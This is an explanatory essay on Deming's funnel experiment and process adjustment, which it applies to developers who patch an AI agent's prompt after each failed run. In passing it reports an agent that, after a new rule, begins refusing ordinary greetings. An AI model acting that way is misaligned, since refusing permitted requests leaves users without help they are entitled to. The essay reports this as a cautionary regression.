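# Deming's funnel experiment and the practice of changing an AI agent's prompt after every failure

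## Stable processes, two kinds of causes, and an agent's written instructions

The funnel experiment is a classroom demonstration that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming used to teach managers about variation. Someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, notes where it stops, and follows one of four rules for placing the funnel before the next drop. The Deming Institute describes the goal as getting the marble to stop as close to the target as possible. Leaving the funnel alone works best. Moving it after every drop to make up for the last miss produces a wider scatter. Deming credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, a statistician at the Nashua Corporation, according to Georgantzas and Orsini's *Tampering Dynamics*.

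An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps. When an agent gets a task wrong, its developer often adds a sentence to its written instructions to prevent the same failure. This resembles moving the funnel after each drop, but whether it is the same mistake depends on how the agent's results vary and on what caused the failure. The terms for describing both come from factory quality control.

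### Common causes and special causes

Walter Shewhart worked out the basic ideas at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Shewhart (1931) began *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* with an exercise in which the reader writes the letter *a* and then tries to write more exactly like it. Nobody can, because the paper and pencil lead are uneven and countless other influences act on the hand. Yet one person's letters stay within a certain range, and a reader can tell them from another person's. Shewhart called a phenomenon "controlled" when past experience allows a prediction, within limits, of how it will vary. For example, he was quite willing to bet on the share of heads in a hundred tosses of a penny thirty years ahead, but not on the price of a stock on the same date.

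A process is stable if its results vary but their average and spread stay the same over time. A stable process can still turn out faulty goods at a steady rate for years, a point that Reshef takes from Deming in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*.

A common cause of variation belongs to the process itself and affects every result. A special cause lies outside the usual process, and an investigator can trace it to a particular event or condition. Shewhart called these "chance" and "assignable" causes; Deming gave them the names used here. *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes a teaching exercise that showed both kinds. Student volunteers repeatedly launched a ball from a tabletop catapult without changing any setting. The distances averaged 82 inches and, with one exception, lay between about 77 and 88. Common causes, such as slight movements of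 the catapult and small differences in how the inspector read the tape, can produce that much spread. The exception, a launch of 74 inches, had a special cause, because something slipped.

The usual tool for telling the two kinds of causes apart is Shewhart's control chart, which plots results over time with an upper and a lower limit calculated from those results. A point outside the limits counts as a sign of a special cause. The limits depend on how much data each point is based on, so the same failure rate can fall outside them in one case and inside them in another. In one month of Shewhart's records, 15 of 498 pieces of one type of apparatus failed inspection. In another month, 3 of 99 pieces of a second type failed. Both rates are about 3%, and both types had a yearly average near 1%. The first result was outside the limits, and luck alone would produce it in fewer than one month in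 a thousand. The second was inside them, because a sample of 99 will show three or more failures by luck in about one month out of fourteen.

Anyone who has to react to results can therefore make two kinds of mistake. Deming's *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) describes them using a worker at a machine, who may adjust it when it should be left alone, or leave it alone when it needs adjusting. The worker makes the first mistake by taking a common cause for a special one, and the second by taking a special cause for a common one. The worker can avoid the first entirely by never adjusting the machine, or the second by adjusting it after every piece, but nobody can avoid both all the time, as Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) explains in a summary of Deming's teaching. Shewhart set his limits where he expected the combined cost of the two mistakes to be lowest.

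### Tampering and improvement

Tampering means making the first mistake, which is to attribute a result of common causes to a special cause, and then changing the process to correct that result.

In the second stage of the catapult exercise, Shraim gave the students a target of 80 inches and let them change the rubber band, the elevation and other settings as they went. Their average moved slightly closer to the target, from 82.1 to 78.9 inches, but the distance between the control limits grew from 11.1 inches to 28.1. In the third stage, the students stopped aiming for the target and made a few simple changes to how they worked: they held the catapult steady, released the ball the same way every time, and watched where it landed. The distance between the limits fell to 8.9 inches. This was a small classroom exercise, and Shraim allows that practice may account for some of the final improvement.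 But practice cannot explain why the results varied much more in the second stage, when the students had more experience with the catapult than in the first.

The students changed the process in both later stages. In the second they responded to where the last ball had landed, and in the third they dealt with things that had been disturbing every launch. Most of the argument about AI agents depends on this difference. The term "common cause" can obscure it, because readers can easily take the term to mean just bad luck, when it also includes lasting defects in the design of a process.

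Deming's example was a small shoe manufacturer whose operators spent much of their time rethreading their sewing machines. The owner blamed their inexperience and carelessness. But the trouble affected every machine and every operator, which suggested a shared cause, and a few tests showed that it was the poor thread the owner had been buying at bargain prices. The thread was a common cause, even though it was also a specific, permanent fault, and switching to better thread removed it.

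So the advice to leave a stable process alone is incomplete. Deming agreed with Shewhart that variation within the limits gives a worker no basis for action. He added that management must not leave that variation to chance, since only management can change the system that produces it. The same change to a process can be improvement if it is based on a study of many results, or tampering if it is a reaction to one. If the shoe manufacturer had switched thread after a single jam, he might have found the right remedy, but he would have had no reason to prefer it to a dozen others.

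Another of Deming's cases is closer to what people who build agents do. A motor-freight company sent its drivers a letter after every mistake, such as signing for ten cartons and picking up nine. The letter was the same for a driver's first mistake of the year and for the fifteenth. Deming looked at 150 drivers who had made 617 mistakes in a year, and calculated that chance alone could plausibly give one driver as many as eleven. Seven drivers had twelve or more, and they accounted for 112 of the mistakes. For the other 505, in his view, the company was blaming drivers for the system's faults or for ordinary chance. The seven turned out to have harder routes or higher mileage than their colleagues. The count had correctly picked out drivers whose situation was different, but the company was wrong to assume in its letters that the cause was carelessness.

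Deming believed that faults of the system caused far more trouble than special causes did. According to Hunter's *Knowledge of Variation*, he put the split at 85% to 15% in 1975 and later raised the system's share to 94%. He offered these figures only as a reflection of his consulting experience, and they are not estimates for software.

### What an agent consists of

An AI agent works through a task in a loop. The language model reads the task, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and chooses the next step. The harness is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does: its instructions, tools, memory, checks and control code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task (Anthropic calls this a "trial").

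The prompt is the part of the harness made up of standing written instructions, which the agent reads before or during a run. It may describe the tools, specify the output format, and set rules of conduct. Coding agents commonly read part of it from a file in the project folder, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Anyone who can edit a text file can change the prompt in seconds.

The same agent, with the same prompt, can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero there should be none, but rounding and the way the hardware groups its calculations still cause small differences. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of 500 programming tasks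 and compared them token by token. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Everything an agent has already read and written affects what it writes next, so a small early difference could lead to a different strategy.

The effect on single tasks is large. One agent in that study solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so it would both pass and fail 37% of the tasks within five tries. Overall scores varied much less. Across the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten complete passes through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that operate websites, where two sets of runs can have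 nearly identical success rates and still disagree on many individual tasks. Shewhart also found a steady average over unpredictable single results in his handwritten letters. As long as nobody changes the agent, its tools or its mix of tasks, treating it as a stable process is a reasonable first approximation.

Treating an agent as a stable process is only an approximation, because special causes affect agents too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) repeated professional tasks five times under identical conditions with five agent configurations. They excluded runs that had failed because an account was out of credit or the agent's isolated test computer had stopped working, which Deming would have called special causes. In the remaining runs, scores on between 18% and 46% of the tasks, depending on the agent, still varied between passing, partial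 and failing.

Agents can also face a fixed obstacle like bad thread. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Doubao scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. Three runs are few, but a score that low every time suggests a fixed obstacle more than bad luck. The obstacle may be in the task rather than the agent. Anthropic advises that when a capable model fails a task on every one of many runs, the task is most likely broken. For instance, its tests might look for a file in a location not given in the instructions.

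### The patch

A patch is a change to the prompt in response to a failure, usually an added rule. For example, if a shop's support agent helps a customer with a school essay, the developer might add the rule "Decline any request that has nothing to do with our products." *Improving Your Agent* (@_rchaves_ and @andrewgardejoia, 2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools for agents, describes a new instruction as the first fix that comes to mind. Its reasons are sensible: the prompt is quick to edit, the rule directly addresses the failure, and the failed test usually passes on the next run.

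A success after a new rule is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. If the agent already passed the task on nine runs out of ten, it has a 90% chance of passing the next run without the rule. A developer who adds a rule after a failure and then sees a success will naturally credit the rule.

The rule also stays in the prompt and applies to every later run, including runs on tasks that never caused trouble. The guide gives the example of an agent that learns to refuse out-of-scope requests and then starts refusing greetings. Such a failure, on a task the agent handled before the change, is a regression. Patching can also leave the original fault in place. According to the guide, a failure may come from the harness (including its tools), the choice of model, the documents the agent consults, the prompt, or the test, and a rule that suppresses the symptom makes a fault elsewhere harder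 to find.

Changing an agent's prompt after a failure resembles moving the funnel after a miss, because in each case someone responds to a single result by altering a setting that will affect all later results. But a marble misses by a measurable distance in a known direction, and someone can move the funnel by exactly that amount, whereas a failed run gives no such measurement. Each move of the funnel also replaces its last position, while rules added to a prompt tend to accumulate. Finally, no position of the funnel will make the marble roll less, but a single sentence in a prompt might supply a fact that the agent had been missing on every run, which would improve the process itself, as better thread would.

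## The funnel experiment and its four rules

A stand holds the funnel at a fixed height above a table, and the target is a dot on a tablecloth or a sheet of gridded paper. The marble rolls around inside the funnel before it falls, then rolls a little further before it stops. According to Martin's summary of Deming's 1993 book, both titled *The New Economics For Industry, Government & Education*, the demonstration uses 50 drops under each rule and a different symbol for each rule's marks.

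Deming included the experiment in the chapter on common and special causes in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), and later gave it its own chapter in the 1993 book. Olsen (2007) quotes the experiment's purpose in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* as "to demonstrate the unbelievable losses from over adjustment."

Deming credited Lloyd Nelson with the idea for the experiment. The Deming Institute says that Deming devised it, but his own credit to Nelson is better evidence. According to an article from NZOQ, the New Zealand Organisation for Quality, Deming was a consultant to the Nashua Corporation and advised Bill Conway to hire an experienced statistician. Conway recruited Nelson, who had worked at General Electric for almost 30 years. Georgantzas and Orsini report that, for the results, Deming also acknowledged Lord Rayleigh's work on vibrations and sound and Frank Grubbs's work on how best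 to converge on a target.

### The rules

The four rules differ only in where the funnel goes before the next drop:

1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Measure how far the marble stopped from the target, and in which direction. Move the funnel the same distance the opposite way, starting from where the funnel is now.
3. Measure the miss in the same way, but start from the target. Place the funnel as far from the target as the marble was, on the opposite side.
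4. Place the funnel directly over the spot where the marble stopped.

Rules 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because both move the funnel to the same place after the first drop, when it is still over the target, and differ only after that. Suppose the funnel is 2 inches to the left of the target and the marble stops 3 inches to the left of the target. Under Rule 2, the funnel moves 3 inches to the right from its current position, which puts it 1 inch to the right of the target. Rule 3 places it 3 inches to the right of the target, and Rule 4 places it 3 inches to the left of the target, where the marble stopped.

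In *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, Pyzdek quotes Deming's notes on the rules, which are "Memory 1" for Rule 2 and "No memory" for Rules 3 and 4. Rule 2 requires knowing where the funnel last stood. Rule 3 requires only the target and the marble's last mark, and Rule 4 requires only the mark.

Each of the three adjusting rules sounds sensible. Rule 2 is what most people would try first. Olsen demonstrates it to business students by having a volunteer shoot a toy dart gun at a vertical line on a blackboard about 15 feet away. When the first dart lands to the right of the line, at least some of the class tell the volunteer to aim left, but someone who has done rifle shooting usually disagrees.

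In Pyzdek's version of the reasoning behind Rule 3, an operator gets a measurement 10 units above the target and concludes that the process was set 10 units too high. The operator wants the average to equal the target, so he or she tries to make the next item 10 units too low. Someone preparing a chemical solution might reason this way.

Rule 4 is an attempt to get consistent results without regard to the target. Olsen compares it to trying for a tight group of bullet holes anywhere on the paper, or to an operator trying to match the colour of the previous piece.

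### Why no adjusting rule can win

Olsen's vertical line reduces the problem to one dimension, left and right, and the mathematics is easiest there. Call the target zero. Let f(k) be the position of the funnel at drop k, let e(k) be the random error that the marble adds on its way down, and let y(k) be the place where it stops:

y(k) = f(k) + e(k)

The errors average zero and are independent, so knowing one does not help predict the next. Their variance, the average of their squares, is s². Its square root, s, is the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error. The funnel starts over the target, so f(1) = 0.

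Under any rule, whoever moves the funnel can use only the drops that have already happened. The funnel's position therefore has no connection with the error to come, and the average squared miss is the sum of two parts:

average of y(k)² = average of f(k)² + s²

Moving the funnel doesn't change the second part. The first part is zero if the funnel stays over the target and positive if it ever moves away. So Rule 1 is better than the other three rules, and no other rule can improve on it, however many past results it uses. A smaller adjustment does less harm than a full one, but it still does harm under these conditions.

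Only a change that makes s² smaller can improve on Rule 1. Martin lists Deming's suggestions, which are lowering the funnel, using a thicker tablecloth, replacing the marble with a steel ball, or putting a magnet at the target. Like the better thread in the shoe factory, these change the process, and none depends on where the last marble stopped.

### Rule 2 doubles the variance

Rule 2 moves the funnel from its present position by the opposite of the last miss:

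f(k+1) = f(k) − y(k) = f(k) − [f(k) + e(k)] = −e(k)

The funnel's old position cancels out, and the new position is the mirror image of the last error. The next result is

y(k+1) = e(k+1) − e(k)

Two independent errors, each with variance s², contribute to every result after the first, so the variance is 2s². The standard deviation is √2 times s, or about 1.41s, which gives Deming's figure of a circle 41% wider. On a tablecloth, the same calculation applies separately to the left-right and near-far directions, so the circle grows by 41% in each direction and covers twice the area.

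The last error came from the way one marble happened to roll, and the next marble will roll differently. Moving the funnel to cancel that error adds an equal and opposite error to the next drop, on top of the error the drop would have had anyway.

Rule 2 also makes neighbouring results negatively correlated. The error e(k) appears in y(k) with a plus sign and in y(k+1) with a minus sign, so their covariance (the average of their product) is −s². Dividing by the variance of 2s² gives a correlation of −1/2, so a miss to the left tends to follow a miss to the right. Results two or more drops apart share no error, so they are uncorrelated.

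This pattern can make Rule 2 look effective. After a bad miss to the right, the person moves the funnel left, and the next marble usually stops further left than the last one. This would usually have happened even if the funnel had not moved, because a second bad miss in the same direction is unlikely.

Averages can also hide the damage. Suppose a supervisor sees only the average of every four drops. Under Rule 2, most of the errors in a group cancel when the four results are added, leaving the group's last error minus the error of the drop just before the group. The average therefore has a variance of 2s²/16, or s²/8, compared with s²/4 when the funnel is left alone. The supervisor sees steadier averages under Rule 2 even though the individual marbles land further from the target.

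Georgantzas and Orsini report that this kind of chart puzzled quality practitioners, who asked why the averages under Rule 2 stayed so close to the centre line. The statisticians Sparks and Field answered that the larger variance of the single results had widened the control limits. The averages also stay close to the line because errors cancel out.

Rule 2 still produces a stable process, but with a larger spread. A control chart whose limits are calculated from those results will show nothing unusual, so the extra variation can go unnoticed indefinitely, as Pyzdek points out. Someone would have to stop adjusting for a while and compare the results to discover it.

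### Rules 3 and 4 let errors accumulate

Under Rule 3 the funnel goes to the opposite side of the target from the last mark, so f(k+1) = −y(k) and

y(k+1) = −y(k) + e(k+1)

If the marble stops far to the right, the funnel goes just as far to the left, and the next marble stops near there. The result after that is far to the right again. Working backwards through the drops gives

y(k) = e(k) − e(k−1) + e(k−2) − … , back to the first error

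The position of drop k is the sum of the first k errors, all at full size and with alternating signs. Each error has variance s², so the variance at drop k is ks².

Under Rule 4 the funnel goes over the last mark, so f(k+1) = y(k) and

y(k+1) = y(k) + e(k+1)

The marble's position is the sum of all the errors so far. The marble therefore follows a random walk, a path in which each step starts from the last position and goes in a random direction. The variance of its position at drop k is also ks².

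The standard deviation under both rules therefore grows with the square root of the number of drops. At the 50th drop it is √50 times s, or about 7.1s, compared with 1.4s under Rule 2 and s when the funnel is left alone. Rayleigh had found in acoustics that the combined strength of many vibrations with random timing also grows with the square root of their number.

Reversing the sign of every second result under Rule 3 turns the series into a random walk, which is what Rule 4 produces. On a tablecloth, Rule 3 produces two clusters on opposite sides of the target, in the shape of a bow tie, while Rule 4 produces a trail that wanders off. But the typical distance from the target is the same under both rules. Martin's summary ranks Rule 4 as worse than Rule 3. Rule 4 can easily do worse in a single demonstration, but the ranking does not follow from the mathematics.

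Some descriptions also exaggerate the speed of the growth. Georgantzas and Orsini write of an "accelerating swing" under Rule 3, but the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of drops, so its growth slows. The distance at the 50th drop doubles only by the 200th. SPC for Excel's *Over-controlling a Process* (2006), a quality-control newsletter, says that under Rule 4 the marble goes off in one direction and never returns. In one dimension, however, a random walk is certain to cross its starting point again if it goes on long enough, although the wait may be very long. Rule 4 is still useless for hitting a target, because nothing pulls the marble back toward it.

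Deming's labels for memory look almost backwards. Under Rule 2, the person uses the funnel's old position to cancel it out, so each error affects only two results. Under the two rules marked "No memory," nobody subtracts the old position, so it stays in the results permanently. The marble's last mark therefore reflects every error so far, even if nobody recorded them.

Georgantzas and Orsini ran a computer simulation of 200 drops under each rule. Each marble rolled in a random direction and stopped at a random distance of up to one inch from the point below the funnel. With the funnel left alone, no marble can stop more than an inch from the target, and the standard deviation in any one direction is about 0.4 inches. Under Rule 2 it is about 0.6 inches. By the 200th drop under Rule 3 or Rule 4, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 5.8 inches, although each marble still rolls no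 more than an inch.

### Six drops by hand

Suppose the errors on six drops are +1, +2, −1, +1, −2 and +1, in inches to the right of the funnel. The table shows the funnel's position before each drop and, after the arrow, where the marble stops.

| Drop | Error | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 → +1 | 0 → +1 | 0 → +1 | 0 → +1 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 → +2 | −1 → +1 | −1 → +1 | +1 → +3 |
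| 3 | −1 | 0 → −1 | −2 → −3 | −1 → −2 | +3 → +2 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 → +1 | +1 → +2 | +2 → +3 | +2 → +3 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 → −2 | −1 → −3 | −3 → −5 | +3 → +1 |
| 6 | +1 | 0 → +1 | +2 → +3 | +5 → +6 | +1 → +2 |
| Sum of squared misses | | 12 | 33 | 76 | 28 |

The second drop shows why people trust Rule 2. The first marble had stopped 1 inch right of the target, so the funnel moved 1 inch left. The second marble rolled 2 inches right of the funnel and therefore missed the target by only 1 inch. Because that miss was also to the right, the funnel moved another inch left, to −2. The third marble rolled 1 inch left of the funnel and missed the target by 3 inches. It would have missed by only 1 inch if the funnel had stayed over the target.

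Under Rule 3 the swings build up from the third drop: −2, +3, −5, +6. No single error was larger than 2 inches.

The fixed funnel has the lowest total, as the theory predicts, but the other totals don't reliably show how the rules compare on average. Rule 4 appears slightly better than Rule 2 and far better than Rule 3, but over many repetitions of six drops, the average totals would be 6s² for Rule 1, 11s² for Rule 2, and 21s² for both Rules 3 and 4. The six errors here have an average square of 2, and if s² is 2, the expected totals are 12, 22, 42 and 42.

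The order of the errors caused most of the discrepancy. After the first two drops, their signs alternate. Alternating errors cancel in Rule 4's running sum but reinforce each other under Rules 2 and 3. The same six errors in a different order, +2, +1, +1, +1, −1, −2, give totals of 12 for Rule 1, 10 for Rule 2, 14 for Rule 3 and 74 for Rule 4. Rule 2 now beats the fixed funnel, and Rule 4 drops from second place to last.

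A longer example from Reshef, with 15 drops, still does not rank the adjusting rules reliably. Its squared misses add up to 114 with the funnel fixed, 310 under Rule 2, 1,271 under Rule 3 and 267 under Rule 4. In theory, Rules 3 and 4 have equal averages, about four times that of Rule 2.

Six drops are enough to show how each rule turns old errors into new misses, but too few to compare the rules by their scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a variance estimated from six drops with a fixed funnel has a standard error of nearly 60% of its true value. With 50 drops that falls to 20%, which makes a doubling of the variance fairly easy to see. Under Rules 3 and 4, even 50 drops form only a single path, which may end near the target by luck. The figure of 7.1s is the spread of many such paths at their 50th drop.

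### Deming's everyday examples

Deming collected examples of each rule from factories, offices and public life. SPC for Excel lists some from *Out of the Crisis*, and Martin gives others from the 1993 book, which has 17 examples of Rule 2.

Examples of Rule 2 include a worker adjusting a machine whenever a part is outside its specification, a company changing its policy after the latest attitude survey, someone reacting to one customer's complaint, and Congress repeatedly amending tax laws to correct the last amendment. Another is recalibrating an instrument against a standard. Pyzdek describes the usual form of this mistake, in which someone measures the standard once and adjusts the gauge by the difference between the reading and the standard's known value. If the gauge was right on average, the adjustment builds that one reading's random error into every measurement until the next check.

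The examples for Rule 3 involve escalation. A gambler raises the bet to cover earlier losses. Police enforce the drug laws more strictly, which makes drugs scarce and raises their price, and the higher price attracts new imports. Deming also listed nuclear proliferation and trade barriers under Rule 3.

Deming's examples of Rule 4 include carpenters who use the last board they cut as the pattern for the next, workers who train their own replacements one after another, and orchestra players who each tune to a neighbour instead of to a common source. Other examples are a secret whispered around a circle and an organiser who reschedules a meeting to the time the last one actually began.

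The boards match Rule 4 exactly, since each length is the last length plus a new cutting error. A carpenter could avoid the problem by using the first board as the pattern for every cut. The meeting fits less well, because people are late far more often than early, so its start time drifts later rather than following a random walk. If each meeting starts five minutes after its scheduled time, the twelfth will start an hour later than the original schedule.

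The public examples are much looser analogies. An arms race has no clear target, error or stable process, and the funnel experiment has no counterpart to rival states deliberately responding to each other. The classification is also uncertain, since Martin puts price wars under Rule 2 while Georgantzas and Orsini put them under Rule 3. These examples help a reader recognise a pattern of behaviour, but they are not evidence that the variances derived above apply to it.

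### Over-adjustment in factories

*Over-controlling a Process*, a newsletter from SPC for Excel, gives a first-hand example of Rule 2 from a chemical plant. The plant dried PVC resin in a rotary dryer, aiming for 0.2% moisture. Every two hours someone sampled the resin at the outlet. The operator raised the dryer temperature if the moisture was above 0.2% and lowered it if it was below. According to the newsletter, these adjustments increased the variation, but it gives no moisture figures with and without them and does not show that the dryer would have been stable if left alone.

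According to Andrews (2022), in *Industrial Quality Improvement*, staff at Kodak's film plant in Rochester, New York, repeatedly corrected each product during production in 1986. They coated a short pilot strip, tested it, adjusted the formula, coated a second pilot, adjusted again, and then made the full run. If the colours were still unbalanced, they applied dyes to the finished rolls. Some products averaged six formula changes each time the plant made them.

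Kodak then used statistical process control to look for the sources of the variation. The silver solution flowed at a different rate into each of the kettles used to make the light-sensitive emulsion, so Kodak restricted each type of emulsion to one kettle. Operators had also learned to siphon off as much liquid as they could after washing the emulsion, and the plant told them to siphon down to a standard level instead.

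The standard deviation of the film's sensitivity between lots fell from 10 units to about 1, the same as the variation in the test itself. Some products then went six months without a formula change.

This does not isolate the effect of over-adjustment, because Kodak removed causes of variation and stopped adjusting in the same period. The old corrections may even have been useful, because a pilot strip and the full run used the same batches of emulsion, so an error in the pilot, unlike a marble's error, was likely to recur in the run. The Kodak record is better evidence for the other half of Deming's advice, that studying a process can achieve what correcting its output cannot. He had already written in 1975 that mechanical feedback, which corrects a machine automatically, can help hold dimensions within bounds but does not improve the system and may waste material and machine time.

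The catapult exercise gives a cleaner measurement, though it comes from a classroom. When students adjusted the catapult towards a target, their control limits widened by a factor of about 2.5. Shraim calculated those limits from the differences between consecutive launches. Rule 2 widens limits of this kind by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, because consecutive launches tend to land on opposite sides of the target and so differ more. The students' limits widened more than that. The students could only guess how far a new setting would move the landing point, and each guess could add its own error.

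### What the result assumes

The case for leaving the funnel alone depends on four assumptions:

- The aim is right on average. With the funnel over the target, the marbles scatter evenly around it.
- The errors are independent, so a miss to the right says nothing about the next miss.
- Nothing drifts. The table does not slowly tilt, and the marble's average stopping place stays the same.
- Moving the funnel adds no error of its own.

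The last assumption favors the adjusting rules. If each move misplaces the funnel by a random amount with variance d², the variance under Rule 2 rises from 2s² to 2s² + d², while a fixed funnel is unaffected. Random errors in measuring the miss have the same effect. The catapult students' results probably included this extra variance.

The argument depends on the other three assumptions, which together mean that the last miss contains no information about where the next marble will stop. Any response to that miss is therefore a response to noise. Someone with a real funnel can test these assumptions by leaving it in place for 50 drops and recording the marks in order. The average should be close to the target, the marks should show no trend, and knowing one mark should not help predict the next. If any of the three assumptions fails, past misses contain information about future ones, and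 correcting part of each miss can bring the results closer to the target.

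## Drifting and off-target processes, where adjustment reduces variation

Chemical plants seldom meet the funnel's assumptions. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, a reply to Deming's demonstration, John MacGregor (1990) accepted that active control increases variation in some situations. But he argued that these situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, which had used active control with excellent results for decades.

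These industries make materials such as fuels, plastics and bulk chemicals, and their results tend to carry over from one measurement to the next. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992) explain why in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*. A change in the raw material has both an immediate and a lasting effect, because tanks mix new material with old, plants recover and reuse chemicals, and the equipment responds slowly. A high reading therefore makes another high reading likely, whereas a marble that rolled right doesn't help predict where the next one will go. Engineers often cannot remove the cause. A refinery has to work with crude oil that varies, and it mixes its stock to make it more uniform.

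### A polymer process at General Electric

Vander Wiel and colleagues studied a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. The reactors shared raw materials, and the plant could not empty the reactors completely, so each batch contained some of the previous one. The laboratory measured the viscosity of every batch, and the target was 100 on a coded scale. Operators controlled viscosity by adjusting the amount of catalyst, normally about 50 gallons (also coded).

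The researchers used records of 106 batches made in 1988 to calculate the results if the operators had never changed the catalyst. The typical miss, measured as the square root of the average squared miss, would have been 6.00 units. The operators' adjustments reduced it to 4.15, and a feedback rule based on a statistical model of the process would have reduced it to 2.96.

The model splits each miss into a wandering part, which keeps about 80% of its value from one batch to the next, and an independent part, such as laboratory error, which affects only one batch. The rule keeps 80% of the last batch's catalyst deviation from 50 gallons, because the wandering part fades at that rate, and subtracts 0.4 gallons for every unit by which the last viscosity was too high. A gallon of catalyst raises viscosity by about 1.5 units, so this subtraction offsets roughly 60% of the last miss.

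The plant then adopted the rule. In 213 batches from 1989, the typical miss was 3.48 units, although the underlying process had become less steady and would have missed by 8.62 if left alone. The plant never ran that comparison, so the figures for the untouched process are calculated from the estimated effect of a gallon of catalyst. But the gap is large, and the actual miss also fell between the two years.

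### What a partial adjustment costs on a stable process

An adjustment's gain is the fraction of a miss it is meant to cancel. Leaving the funnel alone has a gain of 0, and Rule 2, which cancels the whole miss, has a gain of 1. The polymer rule has a gain of about 0.6. Any adjustment of a stable process does some harm, so it helps to know how much a partial one does.

With gain g, the funnel moves from its present position by −g times the last miss:

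f(k+1) = f(k) − g·y(k) = (1 − g)·f(k) − g·e(k)

The funnel keeps a fraction 1 − g of its old position and adds a fraction g of the last error, with the sign reversed. The old position and the new error are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance of the funnel's position has settled at a constant value F, that value must satisfy

F = (1 − g)²F + g²s²

which gives F = g·s²/(2 − g). The marble adds its own variance of s², and the total is

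variance of y = s² + g·s²/(2 − g) = 2s²/(2 − g)

A gain of 0.2 therefore raises the variance by 11%, a gain of 0.5 by 33%, and a gain of 1 by 100%, as under Rule 2. The standard deviation rises by about 5%, 15% and 41%.

Small gains add little variance because the funnel's position then reflects many past errors, each at a fraction of its size, and these largely cancel. Gains above 1 add much more. A gain of 1.5 makes the variance four times s², and at a gain of 2 the variance never settles, because each adjustment leaves the funnel as far from the target as before, on the opposite side.

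### Drift and the best gain

A small gain starts to pay for itself when the process drifts. Let N(t) be the place where result t would fall, relative to the target, if nobody adjusted anything. A standard model of drift is

N(t) = N(t−1) + a(t) − θ·a(t−1)

Each a(t) is a random shock. The shocks are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of s², and θ is a number from 0 to 1. If the process starts on target, adding up the steps gives

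N(t) = a(t) + (1 − θ)·[a(1) + a(2) + … + a(t−1)]

Each shock affects one result in full, and then a fraction 1 − θ of it stays in the process permanently. If θ is 0.8, a shock of 10 units shifts the current result by 10 and every later result by 2.

When θ is 1, nothing stays behind and N(t) is just a(t). That is the funnel, with a(t) as the marble's error. When θ is 0, every shock stays in full and the untouched process follows a random walk. For any θ below 1, the variance of an untouched process at result t is

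s²·[1 + (1 − θ)²·(t − 1)]

which grows without limit. With θ at 0.8, it reaches 5s² after a hundred further results. (The wandering part of the polymer process fades instead of staying forever, so its variance would level off, though at a high value.)

The best correction cancels the part of a shock that will last and ignores the rest, so the best gain is 1 − θ. The first result equals the first shock, a(1). Correcting a fraction 1 − θ of it removes what that shock would have left behind, so the second result equals a(2). Repeating this after each result makes every result equal to its own new shock, with a variance of s². No rule can do better, because nobody can predict a new shock from old results.

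*A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) uses a two-dimensional version of this model and describes the same correction in terms of forecasting. In one dimension, the best forecast of the next disturbance is a weighted average of the latest disturbance, with weight 1 − θ, and the previous forecast, with weight θ. Someone who always corrects a fraction 1 − θ of the last miss keeps the process setting equal and opposite to that forecast.

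With any other gain between 0 and 2, the variance settles at

s²·[1 + (1 − θ − g)²/(g·(2 − g))]

The table gives this as a multiple of s².

| Share of each shock that lasts (1 − θ) | No adjustment | Gain 0.2 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the funnel) | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | no limit | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 (random walk) | no limit | 2.78 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

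Using a gain of 0.2 on a stable process raises its variance by 11%, but leaving a slightly drifting process alone lets its variance grow without limit. Even full correction under Rule 2 eventually does better than no adjustment. If a fifth of each shock persists, the unadjusted process has more variance than the fully corrected one from the 18th result onward.

The table supports MacGregor's objection to treating "leave it alone" as a rule for all processes. It does not justify Rule 2 as a general habit, because full correction is best only for a pure random walk.

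### A process that starts off target

A process can also be steady around the wrong value. If a machine's initial setting is off by an unknown amount d, every later result includes that offset plus an independent error. According to *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods*, Frank Grubbs was the first to study this problem, in 1954. Deming acknowledged Grubbs's work on converging on a target.

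Grubbs's rule is to correct the whole of the first miss, half of the second, a third of the third, and 1/k of the k-th. Let m(k) be the offset that remains at result k, so that m(1) = d and the miss is m(k) + e(k). After the correction,

m(k+1) = m(k) − [m(k) + e(k)]/k

Multiplying both sides by k gives

k·m(k+1) = (k − 1)·m(k) − e(k)

At k = 1 the term with m(1) disappears, so the first correction removes the original offset completely, whatever its size, and puts −e(1) in its place. Each later step subtracts one more error from the running total. After n corrections,

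m(n+1) = −[e(1) + e(2) + … + e(n)]/n

The remaining offset is the average of the first n errors with its sign reversed, and its variance is s²/n.

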